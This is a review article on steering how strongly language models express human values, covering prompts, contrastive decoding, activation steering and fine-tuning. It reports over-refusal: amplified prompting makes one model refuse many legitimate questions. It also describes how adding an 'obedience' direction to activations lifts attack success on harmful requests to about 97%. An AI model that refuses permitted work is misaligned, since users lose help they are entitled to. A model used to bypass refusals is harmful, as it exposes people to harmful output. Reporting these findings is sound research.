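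The more useful finding for value control is that one sentence anchoring a model to one value also set its scores on the other 18. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and the scores fell steadily with distance. Five of the six models showed this pattern.

This is convenient for a researcher who wants a plausible crowd of simulated respondents, but less so when the target is one person. Suppose the woman ranks self-direction first but dislikes novelty for its own sake. An anchor on self-direction would probably raise stimulation too, because the two usually go together, and she would get the profile of a typical independent person instead of her own. The only way to correct that in a prompt is to mention stimulation as well, so the prompt has to specify several values. The results are also questionnaire ratings by models from 2023 and 2024,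 not written advice.

### Asking for a particular strength

Kim and colleagues tested written answers, using prompts that stated both a value and how strongly to express it. Their 32 values came from four theories: 12 from Schwartz's, the six moral foundations (such as care and loyalty), the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties (such as keeping promises), and seven groups of human rights. They took 500 questions from five existing datasets of survey questions, value questionnaires and moral dilemmas. They clustered each dataset and picked 100 questions from the centres of the clusters.

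Each of ten models answered first without a value instruction and then with a request at one of four strengths: −2 ("strongly rejects"), −1 ("slightly rejects"), +1 ("slightly values") and +2 ("strongly values"). Most results come from value anchors with these words added. In a second condition, the prompt contained three short texts from the study's reference database, and the model had to infer the user's values from them. The texts came from the matching part of the −10 to 10 scale (above 7 for +2, between 3 and 7 for +1). The ranking evaluator scored every answer, and the result is the shift from the model's unprompted score.

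| Group | Models | Response to value anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly steerable | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Small shifts, especially when asked to reject a value |
| Moderately steerable | Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 | Clear shifts upwards, moderate shifts downwards |
| Strongly steerable | Grok-4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 32B | Large shifts both ways, including against universalism and benevolence |

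The groups don't correspond to model size. Phi-4 has 14 billion weights and Claude 4 Sonnet was a leading commercial model, yet both barely moved, while an open model with 27 billion weights moved about as readily as Grok-4. Differences in training seem a likelier cause. If so, a developer's next model could easily land in a different group. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the grouping is a poor guide to newer ones.

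Sample texts gave the same ordering of models, but large shifts shrank and values that had hardly responded to the anchors moved a little.

The printed answers suggest some reasons the models differ. One question asks whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a personal luxury, and the prompt casts the model as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. Claude 4 Sonnet refused the role, and Phi-4 accepted it but proposed dividing the money, so both count as weakly steerable. Seven models kept the money for the luxury. Qwen3 gave the money away and explained that its values required it to act against the interests of the people close to it, which is perverse but arguably follows the instruction.

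Strictly, the question has little to do with benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory concerns people one knows, whereas a charity mostly helps strangers. Grok-4 connected the two by reasoning that someone who rejects their own family would hardly help anyone else. Kim and colleagues found that this kind of extrapolation is general. Answers to questions unrelated to the requested value shifted about as much as answers to closely related ones. A user whose prompt favours independence might therefore get the intended change in the answer about resigning, but also an unwanted change in an answer about which pension form to file.

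Some values responded much more than others:

- Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and neither did several of the moral foundations.
- Hedonism and most of the rights rose on request but resisted requests to reject them.
- Many other Schwartz values and duties moved substantially both ways. Where the unprompted answers already supported a value strongly, as with security, most of the movement was downwards because the score had little room left to rise.

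Conformity also improved least in Abbo and Belpaeme's test, which used a different model and instrument, so either result is less likely to be a quirk of the measurement. A smaller experiment shows that wording matters too. Kim and colleagues replaced the name of the target value in the request with two related values that make it up or lie near it. The table gives the mean intensity of the answers.

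| Target value | Values named instead | Reject: target named | Reject: related values named | Support: target named | Support: related values named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Conformity to rules, avoiding upset to others | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

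When asked to reject conformity by name, the models still wrote answers that supported it, with a score of 4.7. The score fell to −1.7 when they were asked to reject its two components instead. A value that seems immovable may therefore be one that the models can't reject in the abstract. Splitting a value into its components isn't reliable, since it made humility harder to lower, but it is easy to try.

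The same paper's definition of steerability requires the measured intensity to come close to a requested number, but its main results report how far the answers shifted. These results show that stronger words usually produce larger shifts. Someone who wants +3 for security still has to guess whether "slightly values" will produce it, and the right words may differ by model and by value.

### Setting several values at once

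A real profile contains many values, so Kim and colleagues also put more than one in the same prompt. With two values, they tried both at +2, one at +2 and the other at +1, and both at −2. For compatible pairs, such as benevolence and universalism, the effects roughly added together. When the two strengths differed, the result tilted towards the value requested more strongly.

With opposed pairs, the models instead tended to favour one value at the expense of the other. The failures were clearest when the prompt rejected both values. A person can care little for either conformity or hedonism, and an answer could in principle oppose both, so both scores should have fallen. Often one fell sharply while the other fell only slightly or even rose, apparently because writing against one value led the models to argue for its opposite.

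The five-value prompts assigned strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different arrangements. The value at +2 dominated every time. A negative strength usually weakened a value without making the model oppose it. For example, when universalism was set to +2 and its neighbour benevolence to −2, benevolence moved only towards neutral. When the strongest request was for universalism, conformity could fall even if the prompt asked for slightly more of it.

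The printed example reuses the charity question, with pleasure at +2, achievement and power at +1, self-direction at −1 and stimulation at −2. All six answers shown are to keep the luxury. Several mention the weaker values in passing (in GLM-4's answer, success matters a little but not enough), but these values don't affect the decision in any of them. A yes-or-no question leaves little room for weaker values to affect the answer, and the printed answers are under 100 words. A weak preference for achievement might well show up in a page of career advice.

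A prompt can probably get the model to express the woman's most important value and perhaps a second, compatible one. Listing all 19 values with their strengths is unlikely to reproduce the proportions of her profile. The top value will tend to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites, much as a single anchor does, and a model asked to play down personal security may not mention it at all.

Full profiles carry some usable information. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in a US opinion survey, wrote them into prompts, and asked three models to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than with a prompt that named only the group. The gains were uneven. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell by about three points on regional ones. However, predicting a group's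 most common answer requires only the general direction of its values, which is easier than writing with the right balance among them.

### Profile information that doesn't apply

Most of a person's profile is irrelevant to any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the irrelevant information worsens the performance of reward models, which score or compare answers and which developers use to train other models. The reward model reads a user's profile, a question and two answers, and must pick the answer the user would prefer.

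One study built 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and crossed them with 16 combinations of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. A full profile listed about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences. The best of six models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given the full profile, but accuracy exceeded 99% when only the statements relevant to the question were provided.

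The second figure partly reflects selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations where GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant statements. The drop still shows that adding true but irrelevant facts about the user made capable models fail a quarter of the questions they could otherwise solve. Asking for written reasoning before the choice improved the scores of two of the four general-purpose models by up to six points. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models that reason at length may do better.

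All six models also favoured style over values when one answer fitted the user's values, the other fitted the preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which should count for more. The gap averaged about 33 percentage points. The bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the large number of value statements had not caused it. If a system prompt asks for warm, brief answers and also lists the woman's values, the model may put warmth and brevity ahead of her values.

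A model could be better or worse at writing an answer than at choosing between two finished ones. An easy remedy in either case is to select the relevant values before writing the prompt, as a top-k value prompt does.

### Turning the prompt up by a number

Words such as "slightly" and "strongly" give coarse control. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, replace them with a number. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the same model twice at each step, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference:

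$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

Here $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the logits under the two prompts, and the softmax turns the result into probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$ the custom prompt has its usual effect.

Suppose the next word in the woman's answer is either "resign" or "wait". The logits for these words are 2.0 and 1.5 under her value prompt, and 1.0 and 2.0 under the default prompt. With ordinary prompting, "resign" has a probability of 62%. At $\alpha = 1$ the logits become 3.0 and 1.0 and the probability rises to 88%, and at $\alpha = 2$ it reaches 97%. At $\alpha = -1$ the formula gives exactly the default prompt's logits, so strengths between −1 and 0 should weaken the value prompt's effect. That would suit a mild request, but the reported experiments use strengths of 0 and above.

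Dong and colleagues tested five open models. One benchmark measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far persona statements in the prompt can push a model's stated positions on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. In another, the model solves school mathematics problems in the role of a proficient student. The table gives the score on the first benchmark with a single persona statement, then the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

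| Model | Steerability at $\alpha$ = 0 / 1 / 2 | Mathematics at $\alpha$ = 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 |

Steerability rose with $\alpha$ in every model, but by $\alpha = 2$ every model had lost at least seven points in mathematics. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1. The sizes of the steerability gains are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by topic gives different totals (0.77 rising to 0.82 for the smallest Qwen) and, for Llama, some totals above 1. The breakdown also shows an exception on political views, a topic that matters for values, where the 32B Qwen model's score fell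 from 0.70 to 0.57 when $\alpha$ went from 1 to 2.

The method amplifies every difference between the two prompts. When the system prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only questions in its assigned field, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 increased its refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but also cut the share of legitimate questions it answered from 99% to 44%. Dong and colleagues reduced this side effect by replacing the default prompt with one that described the opposite fault, an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. The model then answered 97% of legitimate questions but refused only 55% of off-topic ones. For values, the equivalent would be to contrast a prompt describing a person who prizes independence with one describing a person who doesn't, so that the prompts differ as little as possible in other ways.

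The study did not test Schwartz values or measure the intensity of a value in the text, so we don't know how $\alpha$ translates into points on a scale like Kim and colleagues'. The method roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also requires the full set of logits at every step, which in practice means an open-weight model. Someone who uses a closed model through a chat window can only change the wording of the prompt.

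## Adding value directions to the model's activations

Activation steering also controls strength with a number, $\alpha$, but it multiplies a value direction in the model's activations by $\alpha$ instead of the difference between two prompts.

### Computing a direction

To get the two contrasting sets of answers that a value direction requires, Han, Lim and colleagues, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026), took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, had a model answer them, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers by whether they expressed a given Schwartz value. They recorded the model's activations for every token of every answer. An answer of 200 tokens produces 200 lists of numbers at each layer, so they averaged these into one list per answer, $\bar{a}(r)$. The value direction at that layer is the average for the set that expresses the value, $R_+$, minus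 the average for the set that doesn't, $R_-$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r \in R_+} \bar{a}(r) \; - \; \frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r \in R_-} \bar{a}(r)$$

Each answer's activations also reflect its topic, length and tone. Over thousands of answers, much of this is similar in both sets, so the subtraction removes it. This leaves the value, along with anything else that differs systematically between the sets.

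The steering rule is $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, applied at every token. Activations in Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the study, are lists of 3,584 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1), and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ turns an activation of (0, 1) into (1, 0.5). To steer towards several values at once, the program adds the sum $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots$, with one coefficient per value.

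All this assumes that a model represents a value as a straight line in its activations, so that moving further along the line means expressing the value more. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It fails for some other concepts, such as hours, which take at least two dimensions to represent.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Han and colleagues tried different layers at ten strengths and kept the layer with the highest average score on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questionnaire scores kept rising with $\alpha$, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell. They therefore chose the highest $\alpha$ that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points, which was $\alpha = 4$ for Qwen 2.5 7B.

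Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, instead picked the layer where the activations of the two sets were easiest to tell apart. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the share of answers that fitted the target value peaked at an $\alpha$ of 15 to 20 and then declined. They rescaled each direction to a length of 1, while Han and colleagues kept the original length, so the $\alpha$ values in the two studies aren't directly comparable, and the fourfold difference doesn't mean that the model tolerated four times as much steering.

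Too large an $\alpha$ damages the text because it weakens the other information in the activations. Layers typically rescale their input to a standard length before using it. If $h$ has a length of 10 and $\alpha v$ is perpendicular to it with the same length, rescaling shrinks $h$ to 71% of the size it would have without steering. If $\alpha v$ has a length of 30, $h$ shrinks to 32%. $h$ includes information about the question's topic and how the current sentence began. One answer steered towards tradition at a fixed strength twice recommended celebrating "traditional holays".

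### ConVA: matched contexts and variable strength

That misspelling comes from a baseline in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a method called ConVA, which changes how to find the direction and how much of it to add.

Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security. The texts that did were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", and the two sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. A direction computed from these texts would partly represent computers and banking, and might push the answer about the woman's job towards password advice.

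To fix this, they had GPT-4o write the texts in pairs. One text expressed the value, and in the other the characters acted on the opposite value, with the setting and sentence structure changed as little as possible. The two sets then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the words that differed, such as "safe" and "unpredictability", were more closely related to security. Three people checked 200 of the texts for all ten values and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable. A hundred pairs per value were enough.

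ConVA doesn't subtract averages. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations:

$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The value direction is $v = w/\|w\|$, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The classifier also determines the strength. For each token, ConVA adds the smallest amount $\epsilon$ of $v$ that raises $P(h)$ to a threshold $P_0$:

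$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|}$$

If the threshold is 0.9, $\|w\|$ is 2 and a token's score $w \cdot h + b$ is −1, then $P(h)$ is 0.27 and $\epsilon$ is (2.2 + 1)/2, or 1.6. If $P(h)$ is already above 0.9, the token's activation is left unchanged. ConVA applies this steering at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering tended to make the output less fluent. Before steering, a value detector checks whether the user's message concerns the target value. If it doesn't, ConVA doesn't steer the model.

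The main test used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and 100 questions for each of the ten values. In each question, the model had to choose between an action that fitted the value and one that didn't. The table gives three people's judgements.

| | Role-play prompt | Direction at fixed strength | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prioritises the value | 30%, 40%, 43% | 49%, 52%, 47% | 79%, 87%, 83% |
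| Answer is fluent | 100%, 100%, 99% | 86%, 86%, 85% | 100%, 99%, 100% |

GPT-4o, which judged the full set, rated at least 97% of ConVA's answers fluent for every value. The success rate was lower for the value power. In further tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, ConVA again had the highest success rate for most values. It also worked when the prompt asked for the opposite value.

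The weakness for fine-grained control is that each answer is judged only as a success or a failure. An answer that mildly prefers security and one that argues for nothing else both count as successes. The threshold $P_0$ might be used to adjust how strongly the model expresses a value, but Jin and colleagues use it only as a pass mark.

On four MMLU subjects, the unsteered model scored 47.6%. ConVA scored 27.2% without the gate, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.5% with it. The gate recovered most of the loss by switching steering off for questions unrelated to values. The woman's question is about values, so the gate would leave steering on, but the answer also has to be right about her notice period. The MMLU result gives some reason to worry about the facts in such an answer, even if it is fluent.

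### Directions from prompted and unprompted answers

Han and colleagues computed two directions for each of the ten Schwartz values, one from answers in which the value appeared unprompted and one from answers for which the system prompt requested it. For the unprompted direction, which they call intrinsic, the system prompt was empty, so the values in the answers came from training and the user's message. For the prompted direction, each user message came with one of 500 system prompts that named and defined the value. GPT-4o-mini sorted both sets of answers in the same way.

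The two directions for a given value partly overlapped. To find out what each contributes alone, Han and colleagues removed from one direction the part that lies along the other:

$$v_{\text{unprompted only}} = v_u - \frac{v_u \cdot v_p}{v_p \cdot v_p}\,v_p$$

Here $v_u$ is the unprompted direction and $v_p$ is the prompted one. Swapping them gives the prompted-only part. The table shows how much each direction raised the target value's score in Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

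| Direction added | Questionnaire ratings (1 to 6) | Written answers to the questionnaire (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted only | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted only | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Directions computed from English had only a moderately weaker effect on the Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean questionnaires, so they capture more than English vocabulary. The directions also affected behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, a separate benchmark. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

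Han and colleagues conclude from these tests that the prompted-only part keeps much of the full direction's effect, while the unprompted-only part keeps little. The questionnaire ratings support this, with 73% and 27% of the effect kept, but in the written answers both parts keep about half. The prompted-only part's advantage may therefore be mostly limited to filling in questionnaires. The ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer.

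Han and colleagues found that the model's wording was more varied when they steered with the unprompted-only part than with the prompted-only part. In its answers to dilemmas between conflicting values, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.402 with the unprompted-only part and 0.203 with the prompted-only part. With the full directions, the gap was much smaller (0.362 against 0.342) but statistically significant. When they steered it towards achievement, the model often wrote "work", "project" and "high" with the unprompted direction, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one.

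The researchers found a similar split among neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Those aligned with the unprompted side tended to respond to situations, such as personal projects, effort and setbacks for achievement, even where the text didn't name the value. Those aligned with the prompted side responded more to keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. An answer steered with the prompted direction might therefore repeat that independence matters, while one steered with the unprompted direction would be more likely to dwell on what the woman could build. Unsteered answers were also less varied when the system prompt named a value, so the directions seem to inherit the style of the answers they came from.

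The prompted-only part is associated with obedience to instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, although the values themselves have little in common. The researchers added the average difference to the activations of models given harmful requests and a system prompt encouraging them to comply. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same direction improved obedience to instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but hardly helped with strict formatting that the models seemed unable to produce.

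The way the answers were sorted may explain this. Every system prompt in the prompted batch asked for the value, so an answer without it is usually one that didn't follow the prompt. The difference between the two averages therefore captures following an instruction as well as expressing a value. If so, an operator who adds a prompted direction for tradition may also make it easier to get harmful answers from the model, and a values questionnaire would not detect this side effect. The unprompted direction therefore looks safer, and it is almost as strong in written answers.

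### Whether the directions form Schwartz's circle

If directions for neighbouring values overlap, adding one will also move the activations along the other. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how closely the overlaps follow Schwartz's circle. They used 20 values, the refined 19 plus objectivity, and computed each direction from 200 questions, each with one answer that supported the value and one that was neutral about it. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. On an ideal circle with 20 evenly spaced values, two values $k$ steps apart should have a similarity of $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$. They compared the measured and ideal similarities using a Spearman correlation.

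They tested seven steering methods. Four derive their directions from differences in activations, as described above. The other three train a direction on the model's output until the model favours the answer that supports the value, regardless of the effect on the activations. The table gives the correlation with the circle for Qwen 3.5 9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It also shows by how many percentage points each method increased a model's rate of choosing the supporting answer over the neutral one.

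| Method | Source of direction | Circle, before tuning | Circle, after tuning | Gain, Qwen 3.5 9B (before tuning) | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | +10.0 | +19.9 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | +11.7 | +17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | +9.4 | +17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | +9.7 | +6.6 |
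| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | −0.01 | +8.9 | +6.3 |
| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 0.06 | +9.6 | +6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | −0.06 | +5.5 | +7.5 |

(Sparse activation steering first re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the direction instead of adding to them, which keeps their length constant. ODESteer moves them in many small steps.)

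Directions derived from activations resemble the circle, unlike those trained on the output. The paper argues that the output-trained methods find shortcuts that work about as well on the target value. The Qwen results fit this explanation, but on Llama three of the four activation methods gained more than twice as much as any output-trained method.

The resemblance is real but loose, since a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The paper calculates its very small p-values as if the 190 pairs were independent, but they come from only 20 directions. Some of the circular pattern may also come from the data, because most of the texts are arguments that annotators could label with several values, and neighbouring values probably share arguments. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for the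 difference of averages fell from 0.46 to 0.32. They note that the correlation for unsteered activations also fell, and suggest that the change in the sample was partly responsible.

Larger models came closer to the circle, with the correlation rising from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model tested to 0.46 for the largest. Instruction tuning moved models further from the circle, which matters because tuned models are the ones people ask for advice.

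Other researchers found the circle in part. Han and colleagues isolated the component shared by the prompted and unprompted directions for each value. The ten shared components clustered by Schwartz's four higher-order groups, but the components that differed between the two kinds of direction did not. In Llama 2 7B, Jin and colleagues found that values in the same group had similar directions, but so did some opposites, including security and self-direction. They didn't subtract the average direction first, so a component common to all value-laden text may have made opposites look alike. The steering rule adds the whole direction, including any common component, so trying to raise self-direction for the woman in that model might also raise security.

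The overlaps also show up in the models' choices. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and tested the other 19. With directions derived from activations, values close to the steered one gained more than distant ones. This pattern was much weaker or reversed with output-trained directions. The paper describes the pattern as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. However, the calculation removes each steered value's average effect and each tested value's average gain, so a "suppressed" value gained less than expected, and its score may still have gone up.

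A method that reproduces the circle therefore can't be expected to move one value alone. Its side effects are more predictable, though, which makes it possible to correct for them. Suppose the directions for self-direction and stimulation have a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 4 units of self-direction also moves the activations 2 units along stimulation. To get 4 and 0, the coefficients must satisfy

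$$\alpha_1 + 0.5\,\alpha_2 = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0,$$

which gives 5.33 for self-direction and −2.67 for stimulation. With 19 values there are 19 such equations, and the corrections can become large when several directions nearly coincide.

The equations set distances in the activations, but the intensity of each value in the text may not match them. Neighbouring values also share a motivation, so removing everything self-direction has in common with stimulation may leave a direction with little meaning. In preliminary experiments with existing methods for controlling several concepts at once, Jin and colleagues found it hard to make the text follow specified value weights, and they left the problem for later work.

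### Why one study found little control

Kim and colleagues rated activation steering less highly. They adapted the persona-vector method, which computes directions for character traits, by replacing the traits with definitions of Schwartz values. They applied it to Qwen3 32B with coefficients from −10 to 10 and recorded the largest shift in each direction. Some values shifted, but they judged the overall control limited. They also trained a small network to turn a numerical representation of a value into either a soft prompt (learned numbers that take the place of words) or a constant added to the activations, but its effect was also weak.

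Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. In the study by Han and colleagues, the same directions at the same strength raised questionnaire ratings by 35% to 44% of the scale's range but raised scores for written answers by only about 10%. Kim and colleagues scored written answers on a scale from −10 to 10, where 10% of the range is two points. Their prompts moved benevolence scores between −3.3 and 6.5, so a two-point shift would look limited by comparison. The two written-answer scales may not be equivalent, and a value the model already supports strongly has little room to rise on either. Even so, the two teams may have measured effects of similar size and described them differently.

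ConVA's high success rate could also come from small shifts. When a question offers two actions and the unsteered model is almost equally likely to choose either, a small shift can change its choice. *Steering Geometry* also counts choices between two answers, and even by this measure the gains on Qwen were about 10 percentage points.

The steering methods also differ. With Llama 2 and the same test questions, a direction at fixed strength succeeded about half the time and ConVA more than 80% of the time. Jin and colleagues found that steering many layers consistently worked better than steering one, and that unmatched contexts reduced success. If Kim and colleagues added each direction at a single layer, as is usual for such methods, they may have tested a weaker version of the technique. They took the best result across all their coefficients, so one badly chosen strength can't explain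 the poor result. But ±10 could be a narrow range if the directions were short compared with the activations of a 32-billion-weight model.

Model size alone is an unlikely cause, since ConVA worked on a model with 72 billion weights. The method used to compute the directions may matter less than it seems, because Han and colleagues' benevolence directions resemble the persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness more than their power directions do. The test questions are harder to rule out. Every ConVA question involved the target value, whereas Kim and colleagues took their 500 test prompts from general collections. Their value prompts shifted answers to unrelated questions about as much as answers to related ones, but this may not hold for directions, which don't give the model a sentence to reason from as a prompt does.

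Scoring Han and colleagues' steered answers with Kim and colleagues' ranking evaluator would show how much the results depend on the scoring method, because the model, the directions and the questions would stay the same.

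## Training the values into the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights once, whereas a steering program must alter the activations every time the model writes an answer. After fine-tuning, the model expresses the trained values without a special prompt or extra software. The training data can be example answers for the model to imitate, or pairs of answers in which only one expresses the value.

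### Imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write a given example answer. If $y$ is the example answer to a question $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. To make a model favour self-direction, a developer collects advice that favours it. In principle the examples also set the strength, because a model that imitates mild advice should give mild advice. It will pick up their length, tone and other values too.

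*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) is an early example of this method. With funding from OpenAI, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small curated dataset that reflected positions they had written in advance. The fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour more than they expected, and larger models changed more. But every user of the resulting model got the same positions.

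### Choosing between two answers

DPO starts from a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same question. For either answer $y$, let $g(y)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives it, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

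The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the loss is averaged over all pairs. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original.

In an invented example, the question is whether the woman should resign. To train for self-direction, the preferred answer is that she should go because she would shape her own work, and the rejected one is that she should stay because her family depends on her income. The original model gives these answers log-probabilities of −60 and −55, so the cautious answer is more likely. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the original, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probabilities are −57 and −62. The preferred answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 7, so the bracket equals 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.31.

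The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. Log-probabilities of −65 and −75 would lower it further, to 0.20, even though the model would be less likely to write the preferred answer than before training. Each pair also records only which answer expresses the value more, not how much more. The final intensity therefore depends on $\beta$, the length of training and how sharply the answers in the pairs differ. A developer has to find that intensity by trial.

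For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh built about 137 preference pairs from their advice scenarios, using those in which exactly one of the two sides strongly expressed the value. They made that side the preferred answer. Pairs of short answers taught the model to reply too briefly and ignore the trade-offs, so they had GPT-4o expand both sides into full advice. Each scenario sets values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other, so the rejected side is rarely neutral, and training for self-direction will often also train the model against security or conformity.

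### Avoiding a separate run for every profile

An ordinary training run produces one model with one value profile. If each of 19 values can take five strengths, there are about 19 trillion possible profiles. Nobody can train a model for each, so researchers either train a separate component for each value and combine them, or train one model that takes the profile as part of its input.

LoRA adapters make the pieces small. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16, the size Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. To combine adapters, a program adds their updates:

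$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta W_i$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ should then set the strength of value $i$. The program must add the products $BA$ and not the thin matrices themselves, as an appendix to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows. Averaging the matrices of two adapters first gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right),$$

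in which each trained update has only a quarter of its strength, and the last two terms mix halves of adapters that never trained together.

Merging whole models uses the same formula, where $\Delta W_i$ is the full difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and the original. In 2023, Personalized Soups merged models trained on separate preferences about how an answer should read. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the damage that merging causes.

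SteerLM, which NVIDIA published in the same year, took the other route. Its training examples carry scores for attributes such as helpfulness and humour, and the model learns to write an answer that fits the scores in its input. For values, the training loss would be $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, t)$, where $t$ is the profile vector of the answer $y$. One run would then cover every profile, and a request for +3 would have a definite meaning. But the labels come from a value detector or a judge, so the model would also learn their errors, and it might handle unusual combinations of values badly because few training answers contain them. Kim and colleagues' soft-prompt network, which had little effect, and the rewriter in *VISA* later applied the idea without retraining the model that answers.

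### Whether conflicting adapters add up

Within a single layer, two updates do add exactly, because $(W + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)x$ is the sum of three separate terms. Across layers they don't. Take two successive layers with weights $W$ and $V$ and ignore everything between them. The combined output is

$$(V + \Delta V_1 + \Delta V_2)(W + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,x,$$

which includes the terms $\Delta V_1 \Delta W_2\,x$ and $\Delta V_2 \Delta W_1\,x$. In each of these, one adapter acts on a change that the other made. Neither training run produced these terms, so neither had a chance to correct them.

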